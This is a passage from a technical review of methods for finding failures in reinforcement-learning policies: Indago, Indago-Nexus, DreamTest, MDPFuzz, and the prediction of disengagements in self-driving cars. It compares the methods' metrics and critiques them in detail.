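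The table compares Indago's two searches, both with saliency and starting from logged failures.

| Task and search | Failures | Input coverage | Input entropy | Output coverage | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, hill climbing | 13 | 100% | 93% | 66% | 59% |
| Parking, genetic | 27 | 55% | 2% | 52% | 29% |
| Humanoid, hill climbing | 3 | 57% | 56% | 80% | 54% |
| Humanoid, genetic | 4 | 38% | 25% | 75% | 44% |
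| Driving, hill climbing | 11 | 100% | 84% | 100% | 87% |
| Driving, genetic | 42 | 100% | 98% | 70% | 13% |

The genetic algorithm found more failures in every task, but hill climbing found more varied behaviour. This is probably because each hill climb stays fairly close to its starting point, so 100 climbs keep much of the variety of the logged failures. The genetic algorithm compares its whole population in each run and returns only the highest-scoring member, so separate runs tend to reach the same region. Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing unless the number of failures matters more than their variety.

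In driving, the genetic algorithm's roads were spread almost evenly over the clusters of configurations, but the car drove off nearly all the roads in much the same way. The 42 failures would have seemed very diverse if judged by their roads alone.

The clusters are also coarse. In parking, the 13 failures that sampling found had an input coverage of exactly 50% and an entropy of zero. Zero entropy means that all the failures were in one cluster, and since that cluster was half of the total, there were only two. A single failure is then enough for 50% coverage, and random testing, with about one failure per hundred configurations, scored 55%. Full coverage in parking therefore means only that a method found both of two broad types of failure. Biagiola and Tonella didn't diagnose the causes of the failures, but some of the behaviours they picked out by eye do look like separate failure modes.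 In parking, for example, the policy sometimes ran out of time before the car faced the right way, and sometimes hit the car next to the target.

### Replay as a rival

In parking, replay found an average of 31 failures, more than Indago found with hill climbing (13) or the genetic algorithm (27). In driving, replay found 13, compared with 11 for hill climbing and 42 for the genetic algorithm. For the humanoid, it found 1, compared with 3 and 4. The parking policy evidently still made some of its old mistakes, even though Biagiola and Tonella had trained it until it succeeded in 100 episodes in a row.

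They then designed a second experiment in which replay would not work. They made training easier so that the policy would master the cases it had failed on earlier. The car park had no other cars, the humanoid's starting pose varied a third as much, and the roads had fewer and gentler bends. Replay now found 1 failure in parking, 1 for the humanoid and 2 in driving, about as few as random testing found in the first two tasks. Hill climbing with the usual classifier found 3 failures in each task. It started from random points because the logged failures no longer helped.

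The parking and driving logs now held only 17 and 13 failures, too few to train a good classifier. Biagiola and Tonella therefore fitted a second network to *near misses*. Each episode gets a number between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail label, and the number is lower the closer the policy came to failing. For the humanoid, the number depends on how close its body came to the height that counts as a fall, and for the car in the driving task, it depends on how far the car strayed from the middle of the road.

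Hill climbing towards low values of this number found 3 failures in parking, 12 for the humanoid and 10 in driving. The gain over the classifier was large in the last two tasks but absent in parking, where the measure was episode length. A long episode may mean that the policy struggled to park or that the car started far from its spot. Near-miss regression therefore requires someone who knows the task well enough to choose a measure that gets worse as the policy approaches failure.

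The near-miss network may be worth using only when the log has few useful failures. When Xu and colleagues compared five simple predictors on ordinary training logs from the same three tasks, the near-miss network had the lowest AUPRC in all three. However, they measured how well each predictor ranked given configurations, and a predictor that ranks poorly overall might still guide a hill climber toward failures.

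### How far the finds differ from the logged failures

Indago would add little to replay if it found the same failures again with slightly different settings. Biagiola and Tonella checked for this by clustering Indago's failures together with those from replay and measuring how mixed the clusters were. They used *Gini purity*, which is p² + (1 − p)² for a cluster where a share p of the failures comes from Indago and the rest from replay. Purity ranges from 50%, when each source contributes half the failures, to 100%, when they all come from one source.

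Average purity was 68% for hill climbing and 81% for the genetic algorithm. Biagiola and Tonella conclude that the two sources of failures are "highly complementary" and that developers should use both. As support, they note that purity was always above 50%, but purity can't be lower than 50% when there are two sources.

A fairer baseline is the purity expected if the failures were thoroughly mixed, which depends on how many each method found. In parking, replay found 31 failures and hill climbing found 13, so the baseline is about 58%. The measured purity for configurations was 60%. In driving, with 13 and 11 failures, the baseline is 50% and the measured purity was 54%. By this measure, the configurations that hill climbing found in these two tasks were hardly distinguishable from those that replay found.

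The genetic algorithm's failures in parking were clearly separate, with a purity of 82% against a baseline of 50%. But nearly all belonged to one of the two configuration clusters, while replay's failures covered both. In driving, the genetic algorithm's purity was 73% for configurations and 70% for behaviour, only a little above the 64% expected from a mixture of 13 and 42 failures. Purity was highest for the humanoid, between 83% and 90% for configurations, but each method had only one to four failures, so most clusters would be pure by chance.

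The paths support a similar conclusion. In parking and driving, failures from hill climbing and replay fell into the same clusters of behaviour, though in different parts of them. The humanoid was the only task in which Indago reached clusters that replay did not. So in two of the three tasks, Indago's best all-round variant mostly found more examples of failure types that a tester could have found by replaying the log. Those examples are still useful for retraining, which needs more of them than the log contains.

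### Configurations that Indago does not try

Indago also uses the rules that governed training. In training, the humanoid's joints start within 0.03 of their standard values, so the search never tries a difference of 0.1. A road must have the required bends, and a parked car can't occupy the target spot. Some of these rules ensure that the task is possible, but together they also confine the search to the range of situations that the policy practised. The choice of settings confines it further. For example, the car park has no setting for pedestrians, so the search can't test how the policy reacts to them.

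When Biagiola and Tonella dropped the requirements on the number and sharpness of bends in a road, the searches found fewer failures. For example, the genetic algorithm with random starts and random changes went from 6 failures to 3, and the corresponding hill climber from 3 to 1. This isn't surprising, because those requirements had excluded easy roads. The experiment is weak evidence of what Indago would find on roads that are harder than those in training or different in kind.

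### Indago-Nexus and the search for variety

Indago's searches maximise only the predicted chance of failure, so any variety in their results is a by-product. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025) made variety a goal as well. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, keeps an archive of the configurations it has already chosen and gives each new candidate two scores, the failure score from Indago's classifier and the candidate's distance from the archive.

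These goals conflict, since the candidate most likely to fail may be almost identical to one in the archive. Indago-Nexus therefore evolves a set of compromises called a *Pareto front*. A candidate belongs to the front if no other candidate is at least as good on both scores and better on one. When the front stops improving, the tool adds one candidate from it to the archive and starts again. This can be the candidate with the highest failure score or the *knee point*, beyond which a small gain in one score requires a large loss in the other.

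Bartlett and colleagues count "unique failures" by clustering the policy's paths, so two crashes with similar paths count as one. The table gives medians over 50 runs of Indago-Nexus and of Indago's genetic algorithm. In these runs, Indago-Nexus used the knee point and a simple distance between configurations.

| Measure | Indago-Nexus | Indago |
|---|---|---|
| Parking: unique failures | 7 | 5 |
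| Parking: all failures | 10 | 14.5 |
| Driving: unique failures | 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanoid: unique failures | 1 | 1 |
| Humanoid: all failures | 1 | 2 |

Indago-Nexus found more kinds of behaviour in both parking and driving, but a third fewer failures in parking. However, Bartlett and colleagues compared it only with the Indago variant that finds the most failures. They did not run hill climbing, which Biagiola and Tonella recommend for variety, so the results don't show that a second objective works better than starting many short climbs from different logged failures.

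The second objective may also not have worked as intended in driving. It rewards varied configurations, but the entropy of the failing roads was 57%, slightly below Indago's 62%. The entropy of the car's behaviour did rise, from 34% to 72%. The number of unique failures also varied widely between runs, with a median of 5.5 and an interquartile range of 6.

The second objective did not improve the failures found for the humanoid. Each run found only one or two failures, so there was hardly any variety to measure. The distance score probably also gives little guidance for the humanoid, because random points in a 47-dimensional space tend to be about equally far apart.

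Indago-Nexus reached its first failure sooner in all three tasks, by 18% in parking, 36% for the humanoid and 67% in driving. Hardware may partly explain the driving result, since Bartlett and colleagues ran a few of those experiments on a second machine that turned out to be considerably faster.

In parking, choosing the knee point unexpectedly gave more failures than choosing the candidate with the highest failure score, about 10 per run compared with 7. The classifier's very highest scores were evidently less reliable there than its fairly high ones. In driving with the simple distance measure, the highest-scoring candidates produced more failures, a median of 50 compared with about 30 for the knee points, but both choices gave about six unique failures.

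Xu and colleagues later tested Indago-Nexus on parking and counted only failures that were not already in the log. It found an average of 5.7 in 50 proposed configurations, compared with 5.4 for Indago's classifier combined with a genetic algorithm, so the two were nearly equal, at least in total new failures.

### Changing the predictor

If the search is limited by what the classifier has learned, a better model might help more than a better search. Xu and colleagues report that Bartlett, Liem and Panichella compared five types of predictor on the same three tasks in 2026 and found that the best type depends on the environment. Xu and colleagues found the same when they compared five simple predictors themselves. With labels from the final policy, Indago's network ranked the parking failures best, with an AUPRC of 0.061, and a polynomial in the settings came second with 0.049. The polynomial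 did better than the network for the humanoid (0.177 against 0.149) and for driving (0.304 against 0.235). Random scoring would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the failure rate, which was 1.4% for parking, 6.6% for the humanoid and 12.8% for driving. All these predictors therefore did better than random scoring, but none ranked the failures well.

A higher score on held-out data doesn't guarantee a better search either. In *Surrogate Reloaded*, Braszczyński replaced Indago's classifier for parking with a convolutional network. The search had a failure rate of 0.62 when guided by a network with a small gap between its training and validation errors, and 0.43 when guided by one that had overfitted. He concludes that networks that generalise well guide the search better than those with high validation scores. However, this is a student project, and the example compares only two networks.

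All of these models predict the outcome from the starting configuration alone. In another thesis, *Surrogate Reloaded*, van den Wildenberg (2025) identifies this as a weakness of Indago's classifier and proposes replacing it with an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. A crash on the last bend of a road depends on how the policy came out of the earlier bends. The training program can log every step of that drive, but Indago's classifier reduces the drive to a single pass or fail label.

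## Simulating whole episodes from the log and counting only new failures

DreamTest, which Xu and colleagues built, learns from those logged steps. Its main component is a *world model*, a network that predicts how an environment will change after a given action. DreamTest feeds each prediction back into the network as the starting point for the next, to simulate a complete drive on a road that the car has never driven. Scoring a road takes a few milliseconds and uses neither the real simulator nor the real policy, so a tester can score thousands of roads before running the car on any of them.

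### From a configuration to a failure score

Researchers developed world models of this kind to train policies on simulated experience, where an episode continues from observations that the agent has already made. A tester has only a configuration. Xu and colleagues therefore added a network that turns the configuration into a starting state, and trained the model to predict the policy's actions and the outcome as well. Each simulated episode runs as follows:

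1. *Starting state.* A network converts the configuration into a list of numbers that serves as the model's memory. The model then draws a second list at random from a distribution that depends on the memory, so the same road can lead to different drives.
2. *Action.* From the current state, the model predicts what the policy will do, such as how far it will steer. It learned this by imitating the actions in the log.
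3. *Next state.* The model updates its memory from the previous state, the predicted action and the configuration, and makes a new random draw. Because it receives the configuration at every step, the shape of a bend is still available when the car gets there.
4. *Probability of ending.* The model predicts how likely the episode is to end at this step, given that it has lasted this long.
5. *Failure score.* The model predicts how likely the episode is to count as a failure if it ends here.

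Steps 2 to 5 repeat until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches the time limit.

The failure score is trained only on the last step of each logged episode. A car that leaves the road at step 200 may have been driving perfectly well at step 50, and labelling step 50 as a failure would mislead the model. As a result, its failure scores for the middle of an episode mean little. DreamTest deals with this by weighting each step's failure score by the probability that the episode ends there. If dₜ is the probability of ending at step t and yₜ is the failure score, the weight is

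wₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ₋₁) · dₜ

and the score of the simulated episode is

s = Σ wₜ yₜ.

Any probability left when the simulation stops goes to the last step, so the weights add up to 1. Here is a three-step drive with invented numbers, in which the car reaches a tight bend at step 2 and a straight at step 3.

| Step | Probability of ending | Weight | Failure score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
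| 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.09 left over = 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 |

The drive scores 0.56. The plain average of the three failure scores is 0.47, the highest is 0.9 and the last is 0.3. DreamTest simulates several drives for each road and averages their scores, so if a second drive scored 0.20, the road's score would be 0.38.

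Xu and colleagues also tried the simpler rules. In driving, the weighted score had an AUPRC of 0.393, compared with 0.217 for the highest failure score, 0.155 for the average and 0.150 for the last step. Using only one simulated drive per road reduced the weighted score's AUPRC to 0.283. Because the training oversampled failures, the scores are useful only for ranking, and a score of 0.38 doesn't mean that the car has a 38% chance of crashing.

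### Accuracy against five simpler predictors

For comparison, Xu and colleagues used five predictors that receive only the configuration: Indago's classifier, its near-miss network, a polynomial, and two methods that interpolate between known cases (Kriging and a radial basis function network). They measured AUPRC on held-out episodes, first with the logged labels and then with new labels from rerunning the final policy. In the table, "best simple predictor" refers to Indago's classifier for parking and the polynomial for the other two tasks.

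| Task and labels | Failure rate | DreamTest | Best simple predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, logged | 2.6% | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Parking, rerun | 1.4% | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid, logged | 7.0% | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| Humanoid, rerun | 6.6% | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| Driving, logged | 11.5% | 0.393 | 0.263 |
| Driving, rerun | 12.8% | 0.422 | 0.304 |

The paper's headline gains of 97%, 12% and 39% are based on the rerun labels. The parking gain is the largest but starts from a very low figure. An AUPRC of 0.120 means precision, averaged over all levels of recall, is 12%, so most of the configurations DreamTest flags are false alarms. This is still more than eight times what random scoring would achieve. The figure is uncertain because each held-out parking set contains only about 14 real failures, and the result varied widely between sets. For the humanoid, the difference between DreamTest and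 the polynomial was not statistically significant with either set of labels.

DreamTest's advantage in driving probably comes from simulating the drive. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained model but replaced the simulated episodes with a simple classifier on the model's encoding of the configuration, AUPRC fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in driving and from 0.156 to 0.121 in parking. For the humanoid, it hardly changed (0.210 to 0.205), presumably because the starting pose largely determines whether the humanoid falls. The drop in driving overstates the benefit of simulation, since the classifier did worse than the polynomial, which never used the logged steps. DreamTest's gain over the polynomial is smaller, from 0.263 to 0.393.

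The simulated episodes don't have to be accurate in detail. Thirty steps into a drive, DreamTest's average error was 0.55 in standardised units, only slightly lower than the 0.60 from always predicting the average logged drive. The simulated car also sometimes drives past the point where the real one crashed. This pushes the scores of dangerous roads towards zero, but the scores can still rank the roads in roughly the right order.

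### Configurations unlike the training data

Xu and colleagues also built five test sets that differ from the predictors' training data, and labelled all five using the final policy.

| Test set | DreamTest AUPRC | Best simple predictor's AUPRC | DreamTest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking: target spots absent from the training data | 0.067 | 0.058 | 0.63 |
| Parking: starting positions beyond the training range | 0.203 | 0.083 | 0.81 |
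| Humanoid: the 20% of starts with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 | 0.231 | 0.78 |
| Humanoid: the most unusual 5% | 0.327 | 0.303 | 0.77 |
| Driving: the 20% of roads with the most total curvature | 0.475 | 0.329 | 0.75 |

DreamTest had the highest AUPRC on all five. Its AUPRC for driving was even higher on very curved roads than on ordinary held-out roads, but the car probably crashes more often on very curved roads, which tends to raise AUPRC. AUROC, which does not rise with the failure rate, fell from 0.83 on ordinary roads to 0.75 on the most curved ones, so the higher AUPRC doesn't mean that crashes on very curved roads are easier to predict.

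Failures at unseen parking spots were much harder to predict, with an AUROC of only 0.63. One likely reason is that curvature and starting position are quantities, so a model can extend a trend, but it can infer little from a spot's number about how hard it is to park there. The log also has no episodes in which the policy tries to reach an unseen spot. The radial basis function network did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.64.

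All five sets use the same simulator, policy and settings as the training data. They test how well a predictor handles more extreme or unfamiliar values of a setting it already receives. None of them contains a new kind of hazard, so they provide no evidence about failures whose cause does not appear in the log.

### Stale labels

Earlier evaluations of these predictors treated the logged labels as correct. When Xu and colleagues reran logged configurations with the final policy, 2.0% of labels changed for parking and 7.9% for the humanoid, compared with the 10% for driving.

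| Task | Configurations rerun | Failure to pass | Pass to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

These percentages understate the problem because nearly all the labels are passes. Based on the logged failure rates, about 60% of the logged failures in parking and for the humanoid, and almost 40% in driving, were passes when rerun. A predictor fitted to the parking log therefore gets most of its failure examples from configurations the policy can now handle.

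Some labels may have changed by chance rather than because the policy improved. Biagiola and Tonella found that the humanoid and driving simulators can give different results for the same configuration. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, trace such differences to causes like rounding errors, the timing of parallel processes and randomness in the policy. They cite research on simulated driving in which repeating the tests materially changed the number of failures found.

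The direction of the changes helps separate the two explanations. If the policy stayed the same and only chance differed, about as many labels would change from failure to pass as from pass to failure. The humanoid's counts, 439 and 406, fit that pattern. In parking, where the simulator is deterministic, changes from failure to pass outnumbered the reverse by more than three to one, as expected if later training had corrected many of the old failures. In driving, more roads changed from pass to failure, by a margin that chance alone would rarely produce, so the final policy may be slightly worse on these roads than the versions that produced the log.

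Correcting the labels did not change which predictor performed best in any task. Correcting them matters more for training, since all six predictors, including DreamTest, still learned from the old labels. Removing the false failures from the parking log would take only 132 reruns, but finding the few dozen passes that have become failures would take about 5,000.

DreamTest's predicted actions have a related weakness. It learned to predict actions from the whole log, so it imitates a mixture of earlier versions of the policy, including any random actions they took to explore. Xu and colleagues suggest that future work use the real policy instead.

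### Copies counted as discoveries

Indago's counts include logged failures that its searches returned unchanged. Xu and colleagues exclude these with their four-decimal rule.

In driving, DreamTest did far better with Indago's genetic algorithm than with simple ranking when all crashes were counted, but far worse when only new failures were. With the genetic algorithm, it proposed 50 roads per run, and the car crashed on an average of 36.8 of them. Of these crashes, 33.0 were on exact copies of logged roads, which leaves 3.8 new failures. When DreamTest instead ranked 3,000 random roads and proposed the top 50, it found 12.2 new failures.

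Two of the less accurate predictors did better with the same genetic algorithm. One that averages ten near-miss networks found 6.7 new failures, and one that averages ten Indago classifiers found 5.5. The other three simple predictors found fewer than two each, so low accuracy alone did not help. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest identifies the dangerous region around a logged road so precisely that the search stays there, while a less accurate predictor's noisier scores may let it drift away.

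Memorisation could have the same effect. DreamTest was trained on the failures from which the search starts, so it may score them higher than equally dangerous roads it wasn't trained on. Its accuracy on held-out roads wouldn't reveal this. In either case, a tester can avoid the problem by ranking new candidates or by barring the search from returning a logged configuration. Hill climbing was a poor alternative in driving. It found 4.7 new failures and took 30 to 40 hours, mostly because it kept failing to turn logged roads into new valid ones, whereas ranking took about half an hour.

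Bartlett and colleagues earlier reported a median of 50 driving failures for some settings of Indago-Nexus. Indago-Nexus also starts from logged failures, so that count may include many copies of them.

### New failures per 50 tests

Each method proposed 50 configurations, and Xu and colleagues ran the policy once on each. They repeated this ten times. The table gives the average number of new failures with the search algorithm that worked best for each kind of predictor. An "ensemble" averages the scores of ten separately trained models.

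| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest, ensemble | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best simple predictor, ensemble | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| DreamTest, one model | 10.2 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| Best simple predictor, one model | 5.4 | 11.7 | 6.3 |
| Random testing or fuzzing, whichever was better | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

The DreamTest ensemble found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best ensemble of simple predictors, though the difference for the humanoid was not statistically significant. Much of its success comes from averaging ten models, which also helps the simple predictors. In parking, an ensemble of Indago's classifiers found 11.2 new failures, slightly more than a single DreamTest model. A tester who already uses Indago could therefore get much of the gain by training its small network ten times. Each DreamTest model takes 20 minutes to an hour to train, while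 Indago's takes less than ten minutes.

The best search algorithm depended on the task. For the DreamTest ensemble, hill climbing was best in parking and ranking was best in driving, while all three algorithms did about equally well for the humanoid. A tester with a new policy wouldn't know in advance which one to choose. Ranking is the safest choice on this evidence, because the DreamTest ensemble beat every other ensemble in all three tasks when using it, although it found only 6.6 new failures in parking.

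Random testing found surprisingly few crashes in driving. If the car crashes on 12.8% of logged roads when they are rerun, 50 random roads should produce about six crashes, but random testing found fewer than one. The logged roads may be harder than those the generator now produces, or the two sets of drives may have differed in some other way. This discrepancy matters for interpreting DreamTest's 12.2 crashes in 50 drives, which are about twice what the logged failure rate would give but at least 17 times what random testing found.

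These counts also can't be compared directly with Indago's, because for the humanoid and driving tasks, Biagiola and Tonella counted a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of ten runs. A road on which the car crashes 30% of the time has a 30% chance of counting as a failure in a single drive, but only about a 5% chance under their rule.

### Fuzzing without a log

MDPFuzz, the fuzzer in this comparison, does not use past failures. It starts with random configurations, makes small changes to them and runs the policy on every result. It keeps a changed configuration to modify further if the policy earned less reward than before, or if the episode passed through unfamiliar states.

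Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, rebuilt the fuzzer and tested it on seven tasks. It found more failures than random testing in six of them. In the seventh, a simulated moon landing where the policy failed only about 0.5% of the time, it did no better than random testing, even though the failures were concentrated in certain parts of the space of configurations. A version of the fuzzer that didn't search for unfamiliar states found at least as many failures in every task, and 175% more in one.

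Mazouni and colleagues gave each method 5,000 runs, and the fuzzer used its first runs to build an initial pool from 1,000 random configurations. With only 50 runs, it has hardly started building that pool. DreamTest learns from thousands of logged episodes before its 50 runs, and the tester needs no extra runs to get those episodes. The comparison in the table therefore shows how much a log helps when the tester can make only a few runs. It is weak evidence of how fuzzing would compare with a budget of thousands of runs.

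### How different the new failures are

Rounding to four decimals removes little besides exact copies. In parking, the car's heading runs from 0 to 1 for a full turn, so two configurations count as different even if their headings differ by 0.0001, an imperceptible 0.036 degrees. Each of the humanoid's 47 settings has about 600 distinguishable values, and changing any setting by one step makes a new configuration.

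The rule also compares each failure only with the log. If a search proposes ten almost identical roads and the car crashes on all of them, all ten can count under the rule as stated. A stricter test could require a minimum distance from every logged failure and from the other new failures. Without such a test, reporting the count at several levels of rounding would show how many of the 12.2 driving failures are close to known ones.

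To check for near-copies, Xu and colleagues cluster the failing episodes by behaviour, much as Biagiola and Tonella did, but they repeat the analysis for every number of clusters from 2 to 40. With ranking, DreamTest's failures covered the most clusters in parking and for the humanoid at almost every number. In driving, several simple predictors covered more when there were few clusters, and DreamTest covered the most when there were many.

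Some of this lead comes from finding more failures. Suppose there are 40 equally common behaviours and each failure shows one of them at random. A method that finds 12.2 failures would then cover between 10 and 11 behaviours, while one that finds 6.8 would cover about 6, even though neither is better at finding variety. The driving result with few clusters gives some reason to doubt that the method is better at this, because some simple predictors covered a larger number of broad types of behaviour there with fewer crashes. The genetic algorithm's 3.8 new driving failures fell into an average of 1.1 clusters, so most of them were probably variations on one crash.

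Xu and colleagues acknowledge that failures in different clusters may have the same cause. They pad the end of each shorter episode with zeros to make all episodes the same length, so the time of the crash affects the clustering. If the policy turns too late into tight bends, a crash on the first bend and a crash on the last could be put in different clusters.

*Delta debugging* gets closer to the cause. It removes parts of a failing test and reruns it, keeping each cut that still produces the failure, until every remaining part is needed to reproduce it. If two crashes reduce to the same short stretch of road, they probably share a cause. Valle and colleagues adapted the method to simulators whose results vary between runs by repeating each shortened test and checking statistically that the same type of failure still occurs. They tried it on lift scheduling, a mobile robot and a robot arm,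 and the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. The method needs many simulator runs, because each crash requires many shortened versions and each version may need several runs. Diagnosing a dozen new crashes could easily take more drives than the 50 it took to find them.

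## Learning from the recorded failures of vehicles and robots in use

Delta debugging works because a tester can rerun a failed episode with one part removed. A company with cars on public roads can't restage a failed drive with the same traffic, light and pedestrians. It has to learn from sensor recordings, and usually has only one for each failure.

These recordings contain few failures for the amount of driving they cover. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) extracts about 2,500 disengagements (handovers by the system or takeovers by the driver) from terabytes of data that BMW's development cars collected in six months. Better systems produce even fewer. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2025) cites an average of 47,000 km of driving per disengagement in the United States.

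The software also changes while the record grows. An update can remove an old failure or introduce one that has no example in the record. Labels also become outdated during training, but a tester can correct them then by rerunning the simulator.

Causes are also harder to work out. A driver may take over because the policy chose badly, because the perception software missed an obstacle, or for no particular reason. Zhou and colleagues add that the original mistake typically comes some time before the takeover, so the last moment of the recording may not show it.

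### How interventions hide outcomes

When a driver takes over from a self-driving car, the log can't show what the car would have done. Suppose drivers take over 100 times, and the car would have crashed in ten of those cases. The log then contains 100 interventions and no crashes, and it doesn't show which ten would have been crashes. A model fitted to this log learns to predict interventions. Even if it predicts them perfectly, nine in ten of its warnings will be about situations in which the car would not have crashed.

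The log can also wrongly record a success when the driver doesn't notice a danger and the car gets through by luck. A nervous driver and a relaxed one can therefore produce quite different logs for the same policy.

Kuhn counts every disengagement as a failure, although he acknowledges that not all of them would have led to a crash. He does so because crashes are too rare to learn from, and a takeover is a human expert's judgement that the car was driving unsafely. Collecting these judgements takes no extra work because test cars need a safety driver anyway.

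Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, avoided interventions by letting humans do all the driving. They trained a network to choose a speed and steering angle from camera images and recent driving data, then compared its choices with those of human drivers in Switzerland. They counted a failure whenever the two differed by more than a threshold, the loosest being 10 degrees of steering or 5 km/h. They trained a second network to predict whether a failure would occur within the next two seconds. For this they used drives that the first network had not been trained on, because a driving model makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data.

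They then simulated handing the most hazardous quarter of the driving to a human. By their measure, this was safer than handing over at regular intervals, by 154% under the loosest threshold and 19% under the strictest. But disagreeing with a human is not always a mistake. The network often "failed" at intersections, partly because it had no information about where the driver was going. If it steered left and the human turned right, both directions may have been safe.

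### Predicting disengagements in Munich

Kuhn's thesis came out of a project between the Technical University of Munich and BMW. He used the ten seconds before each of 2,549 disengagements and an equal number of ten-second stretches of uninterrupted driving, about 14 hours in all. The drives covered city streets and highways around Munich in sun, rain, snow and fog.

The simplest version of his predictor uses five measurements of the car's state: speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. It works as follows:

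1. Cut each ten-second recording into overlapping samples of between one and five seconds, with ten measurements per second.
2. Label every sample from a recording that ended in a disengagement as a failure, and all others as successes.
3. Train an LSTM, a network for sequences, to output the probability that a sample is a failure.
4. In use, average the most recent outputs, so that a bump in the road doesn't set off a warning.

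Kuhn labels the seconds before a failure as failures too, because he wants a warning before anything has visibly gone wrong. DreamTest, by contrast, trains its failure score only on an episode's last step.

Two other versions use camera images and the car's planned paths. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues, 2020) combines a camera model and a state model by averaging their probabilities. The camera model recognises difficult places such as crowded intersections several seconds ahead, while the state model detects sudden braking or swerving just before a failure. If the camera model outputs 0.8 at a busy crossing and the state model outputs 0.3 because the car is still moving smoothly, the combined probability is 0.55.

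This combination was more than 85% accurate seven seconds ahead, with false alarms on 20% of the successful samples. Kuhn's thesis later added the planned paths and gives these average accuracies:

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle state | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three | 89.1% |

With all three inputs, the predictor detected over 86% of disengagements seven seconds in advance and raised false alarms on just under 15% of successful samples.

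These figures come from data in which half the recordings end in a disengagement. On the road, nearly all driving is uneventful, so a false-alarm rate of 15% would mean about nine minutes of false warnings in every hour. If the car needed one takeover an hour, less than 2% of the warning time would come in the ten seconds before it. At 47,000 km per disengagement and an average of 50 km/h, the predictor would give about 140 hours of false warnings for each disengagement. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the predictor would miss more disengagements.

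Some of the accuracy may also come from recognising the type of road. Kuhn found that the cars were significantly faster on average in the successful recordings, which he sampled at random from all the driving. They tended to move left before disengagements, which he links to the difficulty of left turns at German intersections. A model could therefore do fairly well by treating slow driving and left turns as dangerous. A harder test would compare disengagements with uneventful drives through the same intersections.

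The method's main limit, which the team acknowledged, is that it can recognise situations too difficult for the car only "if the situations were seen before", according to TUM's announcement of the research, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. Kuhn hopes that with enough recorded failures, the classifier will generalise to new ones. That is plausible for a busy crossing that resembles other busy crossings. However, his test data came from the same six months of drives as his training data, so the test provides little evidence about failures with a new cause.

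Other researchers had little chance to check the results on other cars. *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a related study of the planned paths, used BMW's recordings because no disengagement data were public.

### Grouping failures without preset categories

Kuhn's classifier gives a probability of failure but no reason for it. To repair the policy, a developer needs to know which failures are similar. Engineers usually group failures by reviewing recordings by hand, which becomes impractical as the log grows.

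*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses language models to sort recorded failures into groups. It first reduces each recording to the frames around the failure where the scene changes noticeably. A model that can interpret images then writes a short explanation of what went wrong. A second model sorts the explanations into groups and chooses the number of groups and their names. Because the result depends on the wording of the instructions, the method repeats the sorting with different wordings and merges the results. Finally, it assigns each recording to the groups that fit.

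Gupta and colleagues checked the method on 100 simulated videos of a robot failing at ten kitchen tasks. Experts had already sorted these failures into eight categories, and the method's groups covered all eight, based on a language model's ratings of how similar the groups were to the categories. The method's explanations of individual failures were less reliable. Based on a language model's ratings, 76% of them agreed with the experts' explanations in simulation, but only 57% did for real robots. Gupta and colleagues warn that the explanations can be plausible but wrong, so a developer may repair something that didn't cause the failure.

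To test whether grouping failures helps repair a policy, the researchers applied the method to a robot that navigates a simulated office using a camera. Its collisions fell into groups such as hitting thin protruding objects, hitting featureless walls and misjudging narrow gaps. Retraining the policy with 40,000 additional samples from parts of the building with these features reduced its failure rate from 46% to 18%. Using the same number of additional samples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%.

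Retraining on targeted data therefore removed more than twice as many failures as retraining on untargeted data. However, the groups came from collisions that had already happened, and Gupta and colleagues describe the gain as robustness in "previously failure-prone regimes". The experiment doesn't show whether retraining reduced kinds of failure that were not in the log.

They also gave the list of groups to a failure monitor, which watches a running episode and raises an alarm. They measured the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100%. In a different building, the list raised the score from 40.5% to 50.0%. A conventional classifier trained on labelled collisions scored 78.8% in the original building but 22.4% in the new one. A description such as "glass door" evidently carries over to a new building better than patterns learned from images of the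 old one, although 50% is a poor score for a safety alarm.

The method flags any recording that fits none of the groups. Some of these recordings will be ambiguous, but others may be the first example of a new failure mode. A developer can then investigate after one such failure instead of several, but the method cannot flag a new failure mode before it first occurs.

### Separating real failures from casual takeovers

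Zhou and colleagues designed DRARL to identify the driver interventions that a policy can learn from. They assume that a driving policy fails when another road user does something the policy rarely encountered in training, so DRARL looks for such behaviour in the seconds before the driver took over.

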